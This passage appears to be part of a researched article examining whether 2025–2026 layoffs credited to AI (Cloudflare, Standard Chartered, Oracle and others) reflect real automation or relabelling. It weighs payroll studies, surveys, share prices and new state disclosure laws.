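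A company with too many support staff would also have kept growing after dismissing some of them. To show that AI took over the work, Cloudflare could publish how many audits or contract reviews it completed before and after May, how many errors it found, and how many hours people spent checking the results.

Cloudflare continued to bring in interns. In October, its *One year later* (2026) reported that more than 750 interns had worked across 48 teams in the year since the company set a goal of hiring 1,111. Cloudflare presented them as proof that AI amplifies people's potential rather than replacing it. However, internships are temporary, and some took place before the layoffs, so they don't show that Cloudflare was refilling the jobs it had cut.

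Prince had made a bolder prediction on the May call, when he guessed that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. It had 5,483 at the end of March, so after dismissing 1,100 it would have to hire about that many again. If it does, and most of the new employees are engineers and salespeople, the total won't show how many fewer auditors, lawyers and middle managers the company needs.

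## Finding out whether junior and repetitive roles were cut

Umesh Ramakrishnan, the recruiter in the CNN article, expected AI to affect junior jobs first and then move up. That month's announcements don't fit his forecast well, since Cloudflare's cuts fell heavily on back-office staff such as lawyers and auditors, and Coinbase cut managers. But two companies are too few to settle the question, and most employers don't mention rank when they announce layoffs.

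Junior work and repetitive work overlap, but they aren't the same. An accounts clerk may be the most experienced person in her office after thirty years of entering invoices, while a newly qualified doctor does varied work from the first week. An employer that automates repetitive work may therefore dismiss older people, and one that stops hiring graduates may turn away people who would have done varied work.

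### Why juniors might go first, and why they might not

Employers tend to give beginners tasks that come with clear instructions, require little knowledge of the company or its customers, and take a senior colleague little time to check. The same features make a task easy to give to AI. A junior analyst might spend a day collecting the profits and share prices of ten similar companies in a table, which her manager might check in half an hour. If AI makes the table instead, the manager still spends about half an hour checking it, but the analyst no longer has to spend a day making it.

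In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also distinguish codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and AI trained on text can reproduce much of it.

However, employers save less by cutting juniors because juniors are paid less. Suppose a bank pays a senior analyst $150,000 and a junior one $75,000. If AI does most of the junior's tasks, the bank saves $75,000 by cutting her job. If AI helps the junior enough that she can do the senior's work, the bank saves twice as much by cutting the senior. Which job the bank has more reason to cut therefore depends on whether AI mainly does what juniors already know how to do or supplies what they haven't learned yet.

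Juniors may also learn new tools faster than their managers, and they eventually become senior staff. A company that hires no juniors for five years will later have to recruit people trained elsewhere, which can't work if every company stops hiring them. But that problem comes years later, so it may not stop an employer from cutting junior roles now.

### Standard Chartered's support staff

On 19 May 2026 Standard Chartered announced one of the largest plans by a bank to cut repetitive work, saying it would eliminate more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030. FStech's *Standard Chartered to cut 7,800 roles as AI expands* cited a Reuters calculation of more than 7,000 job cuts among more than 52,000 support staff. The 7,800 in the headline is 15% of 52,000, so the two totals are compatible.

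The chief executive, Bill Winters, said the affected functions included human resources, risk and compliance, according to The Next Web (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), said that back-office centres in Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw would be hit hardest. Centres like these do a lot of routine processing, but a list of departments and cities doesn't show how senior the affected staff are. A compliance department can include a clerk who checks customers' passports and a lawyer who deals with regulators.

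Winters came closest to describing the rank of the affected staff in a remark that got him into trouble. He said the plan wasn't cost-cutting but "replacing, in some cases, lower-value human capital" with the money the bank was investing (City AM, *Standard Chartered bets on AI as it cuts ‘lower value human capital’*). He could have meant low-paid staff, or staff whose work the bank expected to matter less.

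凤凰网 reported that Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the remark disturbing, and that Hong Kong's banking regulator asked the bank whether it was using AI as a pretext for layoffs. According to Fintech News Singapore, Winters sent staff a memo acknowledging that reports of his comments may have worried them. He also apologised on LinkedIn to colleagues he had upset.

He returned to the subject at a Hong Kong summit on 3 November. He said the bank had about 100,000 employees, as it did when he joined 11 years earlier. Over that time, he said, it had automated about 25,000 roles and replaced them with others.

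That works out to about 2,300 automated roles a year. The new plan, if it takes until the end of 2030, will eliminate about 1,700 a year, all from support staff. So the pace isn't unusual by the bank's own account, and the main question is whether it will create as many new jobs as before. Even if it does, a payroll clerk in Chennai whose role is cut won't necessarily get one.

The plan may also involve fewer dismissals than the headlines suggested. Cutting 1,700 jobs a year from 52,000 reduces the total by a little over 3%. If at least that many support staff resign or retire each year, the bank could reach its target by not replacing them. However, Retail Banker International reported that affected staff would be offered retraining or packages to help them move on, so Winters did expect some people to need help.

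Barclays gave more detail about the work affected when it announced about 5,000 cuts in October, including 1,000 it had already made. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) reported that around 60% of the bank's restructuring actions involved support functions. Finance director Anna Cross said these included "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". She also said better customer technology had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that the bank had about 10% fewer employees per branch.

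Call-centre and branch work is fairly repetitive, so those figures support the idea that repetitive jobs are being cut. Software development is less repetitive, and Cross didn't say whether the developers were junior. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but that finding doesn't show how senior the workers were.

### AI agents for analysts' work

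Two weeks before Standard Chartered's announcement, Anthropic released ten templates for AI agents that do financial work. The company's *Agents for financial services* explains that each template combines instructions for a task, access to the necessary data and additional AI models for parts of the work. A firm can run an agent alongside an analyst or have it work through a batch of deals overnight.

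One template builds pitchbooks, the presentations that investment banks use to win clients. The agent lists possible takeover targets, compares them with similar companies and drafts the slides. Banks usually give this work to analysts, their most junior bankers, many of them recent graduates. Other templates write meeting briefs, update financial models, reconcile ledgers and assemble files for "know your customer" identity checks.

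In its release, Anthropic mentions credit memos, which set out the case for or against a loan, only in connection with a Microsoft Word add-in that is separate from the agents. The add-in edits memos to fit a firm's templates, which saves an analyst much less time than if AI wrote them. Quartz (2026), however, listed "drafting credit memos" among the agents' tasks.

Anthropic never calls these tasks junior, and some of them aren't. One template is for reviewing valuations and another is for checking financial statements, work that more experienced staff often do. If AI takes over some of the checking as well as the drafting, a bank may need fewer people at both levels.

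Anthropic says that people review and approve the work before it goes to a client, so by its own account this is task automation. The customers it quotes praise the speed and quality of the tools, but none mentions employing fewer analysts. A bank with many analysts doing similar work could pool the hours they save and cut jobs. It could also pitch to more clients, or hire fewer graduates the following year.

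### Young workers at technology companies

The most widely quoted figure on young technology workers comes from Pave, which sells pay-management software. The share of staff aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley’s graying workforce* (2025). Pave's data covered more than 8,300 companies, but these percentages are only for the large public ones.

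Companies did not necessarily get rid of half their young staff, because people also leave this age group by turning 26. If these companies had hired nobody and lost nobody after January 2023, everyone in the group who was older than about 23 years and five months at the time would have turned 26 by August 2025, 31 months later. If ages were spread evenly, just over half the group would have aged out, and its share would have fallen from 15% to about 7%.

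That is nearly the whole fall that Pave found, and it involves no dismissals. Real companies hired some young people and laid off others, so nobody can work out from these percentages how many they laid off. But Pave lists layoffs, which tend to affect juniors more, as one likely reason the average technology worker is getting older. Its chief executive, Matt Schulman, emphasised hiring, writing on LinkedIn that recent graduates were "struggling to find jobs".

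Quartz reported a smaller decline at private technology companies, from 9.3% in January 2023 to 6.7% in July 2025. The large public companies had also reached 6.7% by then. Both groups had access to AI, but the public companies started with a much younger workforce, as one would expect if they had hired too many graduates during the pandemic boom.

These figures are more than a year old, although Fortune (2026) was still quoting them in July. Newer payroll data cover many industries and run to June 2026. Before these data came out, a survey of chief executives had already attracted headlines about junior jobs.

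### What chief executives said they planned

In May, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 40% of chief executives planned to cut junior roles within two years. The figure comes from a survey by the New York Stock Exchange and the Oliver Wyman Forum, the consultancy Oliver Wyman's think tank. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 415 chief executives, collected between 12 January and 13 March 2026. More than half were in North America, and only 36 were in Asia-Pacific.

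The survey asked how executives expected their "workforce pyramid shape (seniority mix)" to change over the next one to two years, and 43% expected to shift away from junior roles. It didn't ask whether they would lay off junior staff. A company with 40 junior and 60 senior employees could make that shift without laying off any juniors by hiring 20 more senior people, which would reduce the junior share of its workforce from 40% to a third.

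The sponsors described the result in several ways. Kreacic and colleagues write of "planning to shift away from junior roles" but also of companies "reducing junior roles". Oliver Wyman's press release, *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), refers to plans to "deprioritize hiring for junior roles". These phrases could mean dismissals, fewer vacancies or a different mix of recruits. The question also didn't mention AI, so some executives may have been thinking of costs or the economy.

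Still, that was a large increase from 2025, when only 17% expected to shift away from junior roles. The 2025 survey had just 165 respondents, but the trends held up when the researchers checked them in a matched sample of companies listed on the exchange. In response to a separate question, 29% of executives said they planned to reduce their workforce by more than 5%, while 45% planned to keep it about the same size.

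The press release also included the more hopeful finding that 24% of the companies leading in AI planned to hire more juniors. The full report, which defines these leaders by their financial returns from AI, shows that 50% of them were shifting away from juniors. Only 12% of respondents, about 50 companies, qualified as leaders, so the 24% represents about a dozen chief executives.

### How the Stanford researchers got 19%

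Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, all at Stanford University, used payroll records from ADP to see what employers had done. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, based on estimates of how much language models could help with each task, and divided them into five groups.

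Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed groups.

The 19% is the employment gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and those in less exposed jobs, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Overall, employment in this age group fell by only 2%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

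Readers may also overestimate how fast the gap is growing if they compare it with the 13% relative decline that the researchers emphasised in the first version of the study in 2025. They calculated that figure with a different method. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months.

They also looked at hiring and departures separately and found that the gap came from hiring. Young people in the most exposed occupations left their jobs at a lower rate than before 2022, and that rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. If employers had been dismissing them in large numbers, the rate should have risen.

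Some layoffs could still be hidden in these figures. Departures normally include resignations, and people resign less often when jobs are scarce, so layoffs could rise while total departures fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in AI-exposed work.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the person hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not consistently in those where they mostly worked with the AI. This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because other causes, such as higher interest rates, wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

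### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Fortune (2026) reported in June that economists at Google had blamed interest rates for the gap. The timing makes this plausible, since US rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Employers often respond to higher rates by hiring less, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that were similarly sensitive to interest rates. They also compared occupations with similar levels of remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners, and occupations with similar shares of workers with degrees. The table shows how young people's employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. It uses a sample of firms with records going back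 to 2018.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Change relative to the least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference. The measure isn't ideal because it's based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. But the gap kept growing after rates peaked, which is harder to explain if rates caused it.

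Overhiring is a better explanation for part of the decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changed the results, so overhiring in the technology industry can't account for most of them.

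Education is the most serious challenge, because adjusting for it halves the gap, from about 18 points to about 9. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their schooling. It could also mean that AI is replacing what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the two estimates as a range.

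The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. For 2022 to 2024, the researchers found a gap of 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources were close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differed mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights its survey.

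The evidence is therefore strongest for office work, which is also where many AI layoff announcements come from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the decline. AI probably contributed to it, but the evidence so far doesn't support attributing the full 19% to AI.

### Young people's hiring in France

French researchers found a similar pattern under different employment laws. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, 8 October 2026), reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

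Hiring can fall without changing total employment if departures fall by the same amount. Suppose a company used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100, and now hires 80 and loses 80. It stays the same size but hires 20 fewer people each year, many of whom would have been young.

French newspapers and websites presented the findings in starker terms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), whose title means "Remote employees are the first to be replaced by AI", cited a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. But an employer that hires fewer juniors hasn't replaced any employee, remote or not. Jobs that people can do from home are often also the most exposed to AI, so the effects of remote work and AI exposure are hard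 to separate.

### What layoff announcements leave out

Challenger's tables don't show whether the cuts fell on junior staff, because they divide job cuts by reason, industry and location but not by age, grade or length of service. The 21,490 cuts attributed to AI in April could have been mostly graduates or mostly managers.

Recording seniority would solve only part of the problem, because Challenger doesn't count jobs that employers leave unfilled. If one company lays off 100 graduates and another hires 100 fewer than usual, the effect on young people looking for work is similar, but Challenger counts only the first company's cuts. The Stanford and French findings suggest that the second kind of company is more common.

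An individual announcement can still be informative if the employer names a job or a grade. Coinbase said it was removing "pure managers", and the dispute over Montefiore's 12 nurses concerned one job. Naming only a department, such as compliance, is much weaker evidence, and so is a phrase like "lower-value human capital".

Job titles can mislead too, because an "analyst" may be a new graduate at one bank and have ten years' experience at another. To find out whether a company cut its junior staff, a reader would need to know how many people it employed in each grade before and after the layoff, and how many it dismissed and hired in each. The hiring figures matter most for graduates but are the least likely to appear in a layoff announcement.

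## Testing whether a layoff was relabelled as AI-driven

Even a complete list of the jobs an employer cut, by grade, wouldn't show why the employer cut them. A bank that dismisses junior analysts and credits AI may have hired too many in 2021. The announcement is AI washing if the bank would have dismissed them without AI.

### A cut that would have happened anyway

An employer can be guilty of AI washing even when AI does the work. Suppose the firm with three accounts clerks loses some orders, so it receives 400 invoices a week instead of 600, and in the same month it buys the software that enters invoices. Without the software, 400 invoices need two clerks. With it, each invoice takes 8 minutes, so 400 take a little over 53 hours, which is too much for one person and still needs two. If the firm lets the third clerk go and tells her that AI now enters the invoices, its claim about the software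 is true, but she would have lost her job even if the firm hadn't bought it.

Conversely, a firm may dismiss a clerk because it wrongly believes that software can do her job. AI does none of her work, but she would still be employed if the firm had never considered using it. The firm has misjudged AI rather than engaged in AI washing, although some writers use the term more loosely. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* applies it to financially motivated cuts that a company attributes to AI efficiencies "that don't yet exist or aren't fully implemented".

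For a large layoff, the question is how many of the cuts depended on AI:

cuts due to AI = announced cuts − cuts the employer would have made without AI

If a company blames AI for 1,000 job cuts but would have made 600 of them anyway because of weak sales, 400 are due to AI and 600 are relabelled. Outsiders see only the total. Executives may not know the split either if they discussed weak sales and AI at the same meeting and never worked out how many jobs they would have cut without AI.

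Researchers would normally estimate the missing number from similar companies that had the same troubles but no AI. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just as the pandemic hiring binge was ending, so it is hard to isolate AI's part in the weak hiring that followed (Fortune, 2025). In that article, Brendon Bernard, an economist at the job site Indeed, made a rough comparison and found that technology job postings had moved much like postings in the rest of the economy, including those for work with little exposure to AI. His comparison dates from July 2025 and covers vacancies rather than layoffs.

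### Reasons to suspect relabelling

Sam Altman applied the same test when he described AI washing as companies blaming AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do", as Rogelberg reported in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (2026). Altman also said he didn't know what percentage of layoffs this covered, and that he expected AI's real effect on jobs to become noticeable in the next few years. He is well placed to hear what executives say in private, but he gave no example.

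The consultancy Oxford Economics made the best-known version of the argument in a briefing on 7 January 2026. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the consultancy suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was bad news, such as past overhiring. NewsNation attributed the remark to Ben May, the consultancy's director of global macro research. Oxford Economics argued that investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or a hiring mistake.

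They could only suspect this, because their evidence was indirect. They reasoned that if AI were replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, and generally it wasn't. But employers had blamed AI for only about 55,000 US job cuts in 2025, out of a workforce of more than 150 million. Even if AI had taken over all the work of those 55,000 people, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.04%, too little for any productivity statistic to detect. The test therefore provides good evidence against mass replacement but almost none about whether the 55,000 cuts were relabelled. The productivity figures were soon in dispute as well. Rogelberg reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had calculated a 2.7% rise for 2025 and took it as a sign that the benefits of AI were starting to appear.

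Peter Cappelli, who teaches management at the Wharton School, looked at the wording of announcements. He told Lichtenberg that the headline is about AI, but that companies actually write, "We expect that AI will cover this work." He thinks they are "just hoping" and say it because they think investors want to hear it. Coinbase fits his description, since it had yet to build its planned one-person teams when it cut 700 jobs. Wording in the future tense shows that AI wasn't yet doing the work, which rules out job replacement on the day of the layoff. But a company may sincerely hope that AI will take over the work, so the wording alone isn't enough to distinguish AI washing from a real bet on AI.

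Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab gave a motive for relabelling layoffs as AI-driven. She said no chief executive is going to tell shareholders, "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO", and admit to having misjudged the economy for years, and that it is easier to say the world is changing quickly and the company must invest. In Rogelberg (2026), *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, she listed lower immigration, tariffs and policy uncertainty among the troubles executives would rather not discuss.

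Companies that sell AI or spend heavily on it have a further motive to attribute layoffs to it. Andy Challenger told CBS News that after years of spending heavily on AI, companies were under pressure to show the gains. A layoff attributed to AI can look like proof of those gains. Cloudflare's founders told staff that the company was its "own most demanding customer" for AI tools, so they were also advertising those tools when they credited them with making it possible to cut a fifth of the workforce.

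Two labour researchers doubted the AI layoff claims in a Financial Times investigation that The Irish Times carried in August 2026. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute hadn't seen "any compelling evidence" that the firms were automating a lot of work, and thought many of the cuts were meant to impress investors. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, didn't find the big announcements credible either, but she thought AI was letting companies hire less.

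Executives have less reason to impress researchers than investors. In a study that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February, nearly 90% of several thousand executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia reported that AI had had no impact on employment over the previous three years. This casts some doubt on a wave of AI layoffs but doesn't contradict the companies that named AI, since they were few and could all belong to the remaining tenth.

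### Reasons to hide AI's role

Employers haven't always wanted to mention AI. In early 2024 UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the delivery company's history. For example, she said machine learning let salespeople prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers at UPS, according to Fortune (2024), although Tomé had named both the task and the people who used to do it.

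This reluctance lasted well into 2025. OODA Loop's *In recent layoffs, AI's role may be bigger* reported that it was still uncommon for companies to link cuts directly to AI. One exception was IBM, whose chief executive said that AI chatbots had replaced 200 human resources employees while total headcount rose.

Challenger's 2025 figures show how much the count of AI layoffs depends on how cuts are labelled. IT Brew (2025) reported that by July, employers had attributed around 20,000 announced cuts to "technological updates" and only 75 to AI. Challenger suspected that some of the 20,000 belonged under AI, since many companies "categorize related changes more broadly". By the end of the year, the AI total had reached almost 55,000, while the technological-update total had hardly moved.

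Layoffs attributed to AI rose from almost none to 55,000 in six months, but the number AI actually caused did not rise by that much. Some of the increase came from a few large announcements in October, and employers had also begun to explain layoffs differently. In *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason*, Ghosh (2025) noted in November that large firms had become more vocal about AI, and cited the airline Lufthansa, which planned to eliminate 4,000 administrative positions. Companies may have stopped hiding AI's role or started to exaggerate it, and the totals would look the same either way.

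Blaming AI for layoffs can also anger the public. Standard Chartered's chief executive had to apologise for his remark about "lower-value human capital". Amazon may have wanted to avoid such a reaction. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had promoted AI as a way to reduce the workforce, according to Built In, but the company blamed bureaucracy when it cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. If investors valued the AI label as much as the sceptics suppose, Amazon had a good reason to use it but did not.

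### Whether investors reward the label

Share prices offer a rough check on the investor motive. The Irish Times reported that shares in Block and the network equipment maker Cisco rose significantly after the companies announced job cuts. Cloudflare's shares fell almost 19% in after-hours trading on the day it announced its layoffs, according to IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Era*. When RTTNews reported in June that the software company Oracle had linked a smaller workforce to AI, Oracle's shares had lost 5% that Monday and were down about another 2% overnight.

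The fall in Cloudflare's shares is weaker evidence against the motive than it looks, because the company published quarterly results on the same day. Revenue and profit beat analysts' expectations, but the forecast for the next quarter was slightly below them and the gross margin had dropped by almost five percentage points. Investors were reacting to these results as well as to the layoffs. Three months later the shares jumped 18% after another set of results, with no layoff announcement, so results alone can move Cloudflare's price by about as much as it fell in May.

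The effects of unrelated news tend to average out in a larger sample. The Financial Times examined a year of AI-related announcements and found that fewer than half led to a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI as a factor did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index.

So investors haven't reliably rewarded these announcements. But many of the companies were software firms whose shares had already dropped in a sell-off driven by fears about AI, and those shares might have kept falling even without layoffs. Comparing them with the Nasdaq also doesn't isolate the effect of blaming AI. That would require comparing layoffs blamed on AI with similar layoffs blamed on something else. If shares fell by 10% after the AI layoffs and by 15% after the others, blaming AI would have helped.

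The motive depends on how executives expect investors to react, and executives can be wrong about that for a long time. Cappelli described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to lift their share price but never carried out. He said the announcements stopped working a few decades ago, when investors realised that many of the layoffs weren't happening.

### Whether the cuts go with gains from AI

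If AI does the work of the people who leave, companies that cut jobs should tend to gain more from their AI than companies that don't. Two days before the April Challenger report, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published evidence on this from a survey of 350 business executives worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Their organisations all had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology.

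About 80% of the companies Gartner surveyed reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same whether companies reported higher returns on the technology, modest gains or negative results, so job cuts were little evidence that a company's technology was producing returns. Helen Poitevin, the analyst who presented the findings, said that cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return". In *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), she said the reductions looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

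This is what one would expect if many of the cuts had little to do with AI, or if companies cut jobs hoping for gains that never came. Gartner's release doesn't separate cuts that AI made possible from other cuts, so the 80% isn't necessarily the share of companies that replaced people with AI. Counting the companies that made cuts also gives a 1% staff cut the same weight as a 40% cut. And returns can lag because companies pay severance before they see savings, as at Cloudflare.

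Gartner advises companies on technology and recommends spending more on skills and new roles, so the finding suits its business. The executives were also describing AI from the summer of 2025, before the large improvements of 2026.

### Four checks on a single layoff

Surveys and share prices can't settle what happened at one company. The arguments above do suggest some evidence to look for.

A rising ratio of staff to output in the years before a layoff is a sign of overhiring. If a company doubled its headcount while its sales rose by half, sales per worker fell by a quarter, and the company had a reason to shrink whether or not AI improved. This check is unreliable when a company deliberately hired ahead of growth.

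Falling revenue is easier to check because listed companies report revenue every quarter. A company whose sales have dropped would probably have cut some jobs even without AI. Rising revenue doesn't rule out relabelling, though, since one division may be shrinking while the rest grows, or the company may be short of cash for another reason.

The most informative detail in a layoff announcement is which AI system does which work. Andy Challenger described to Human Resources Director a large company that had built an AI system on its employee handbook and benefits data. The system answers employees' questions, and the human resources staff who used to answer them now have longer conversations about careers. He didn't mention any job losses there, but if the company had cut some of those staff, an outsider could have asked how many questions they used to answer and who answers them now. A company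 can give this much detail and still relabel a layoff, as the clerks' example shows, so readers also need to check the sales figures.

People misread later rehiring more often than any other check. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) included Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank among companies reversing AI-driven cuts. Rehiring for the same work suggests that a company tried to replace workers with AI and failed. It is evidence against the company having used AI as an excuse for overhiring, because a company with too many staff would have no need to hire them back. It is weaker evidence against AI having been an excuse for a fall in demand, because a company may rehire when its sales recover.

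### Oracle's 21,000 jobs

Oracle, one of the companies in the Financial Times investigation, is a useful case because it put its explanation in a regulatory filing. It had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, down from 162,000 a year earlier. In its annual report, Oracle wrote that adopting AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

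The sentence about AI in Oracle's SEC filing gives no number, so it would be true even if AI had cost 50 people their jobs. That makes it weaker than The Next Web's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (2026) suggested in calling it the most candid admission yet that AI was replacing jobs at scale. Oracle also cited management changes, product transitions, performance issues and strategic shifts, according to Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring*. The 21,000 figure is the net change in headcount after new hires and resignations, not a count of layoffs.

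The best evidence on overhiring comes from Oracle Health, the business built on Cerner, an electronic health records company that Oracle bought for $28.3 billion. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, estimated that this unit lost 8,000 to 10,000 people, which would be 38% to 48% of the net reduction. Companies often cut duplicated jobs after an acquisition, and did so long before AI, so some of these jobs would probably have gone anyway.

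Falling revenue is a poor explanation for layoffs at Oracle as a whole. Oracle (2026) reported record quarterly revenue of $19.2 billion, up 21% from a year earlier. Revenue from its older software business fell 2% as customers moved to the cloud, while revenue from cloud infrastructure rose 93%. The cuts partly matched this split. The Next Web reported heavy job losses in some older operations and sales teams, while teams working on cloud infrastructure and AI were largely spared.

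Oracle was still short of cash. It spent $55.7 billion on capital investment in the year, almost all of it on data centres and other AI and cloud infrastructure, and its free cash flow, the money left after such investment, was minus $23.7 billion. If each of the 21,000 jobs cost $150,000 a year, eliminating them would save $3.15 billion a year, less than 6% of the capital spending but about 13% of the cash shortfall. The layoffs couldn't have paid for the data centres, but they would have helped, and Oracle had borrowed $30 billion in February to help pay for them.

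Only one report names a system doing specific work. According to The Next Web, AI agents took over the workload of 47 Oracle database administrators in Austin, with three senior architects supervising. The Next Web took the example from Time magazine and could not verify it from Oracle's disclosures. Even if it is accurate, 47 people are about 0.2% of Oracle's job cuts.

An Oracle strategist who lost her job told the Financial Times that managers had pressured staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would eventually replace them. The newspaper called her Lindsay, at her request, because she is in a legal dispute with the company. Her account is evidence of what Oracle intended, but it doesn't establish that AI was doing a strategist's job when she left.

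It is too soon to look for rehiring. Oracle's next annual headcount will come in mid-2027, and the total won't reveal much if the company keeps adding cloud engineers while other teams shrink.

The spending explanation fits most of this evidence better than job replacement does. Cuts made to pay for AI wouldn't have happened without it, so they aren't AI washing. Some of the cuts at Oracle Health probably would have happened without AI, and calling those AI-driven would be relabelling. But Oracle tied only part of the reduction to AI, and most of the relabelling came from headlines that used one sentence in its filing to link the full reduction of 21,000 to AI.

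### Asking employers to state AI's role

Several US lawmakers have tried to replace this kind of inference with a direct question to employers. New York was the first state to ask one. Since March 2025, its labour department has asked employers that file advance notice of a large layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

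In roughly the first year that New York's layoff notices included a checkbox for automation, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it, according to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Over about the same period, from March 2025 to April 2026, employers across the country announced around 104,000 cuts that Challenger listed under AI.

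Amazon's blank box matches its public explanation, which blamed bureaucracy for the layoffs, so it isn't evidence that companies credit AI when speaking to investors and tell the truth on government forms. To prove relabelling, we would need to find a company that publicly blamed AI for a layoff but left the box blank for the same layoff. Even then, the company might have misread the question. New York added the box without changing the law, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, whether AI software counts as "automation", and whether AI must be the sole reason. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

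Connecticut put the duty into law when its governor signed Senate Bill 5 in late May 2026. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) describe the bill as a wide-ranging AI law that takes effect in stages. The layoff provision took effect on 1 October, so only two months of notices exist. The law firm Proskauer quotes the wording that employers must answer. California followed with a law that requires extra disclosure when AI causes a mass layoff but leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

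| Measure | Status | Link to AI that employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | In use since March 2025 | Technology or automation "contributed" to the layoffs |
| Connecticut Senate Bill 5 | In force since October 2026 | Layoffs are "related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change |
| California Senate Bill 951 | Takes effect in July 2027 | AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs |
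| New York automation displacement protection act | Proposed in 2026 | AI or other automation caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part" |

Because the wording differs, the firm that loses orders and buys invoice software in the same month could give different answers in the two states. In Connecticut it should probably answer yes, because the layoff is related to its use of AI. In California it could reasonably say that AI didn't cause the layoff, since it would have let the clerk go anyway. A company like Meta, which cut jobs partly to offset its investments, might answer no in both states, because the layoffs paid for AI and didn't necessarily result from using it. A yes in Connecticut may not mean AI was involved, since an ordinary software upgrade is also a technological change.

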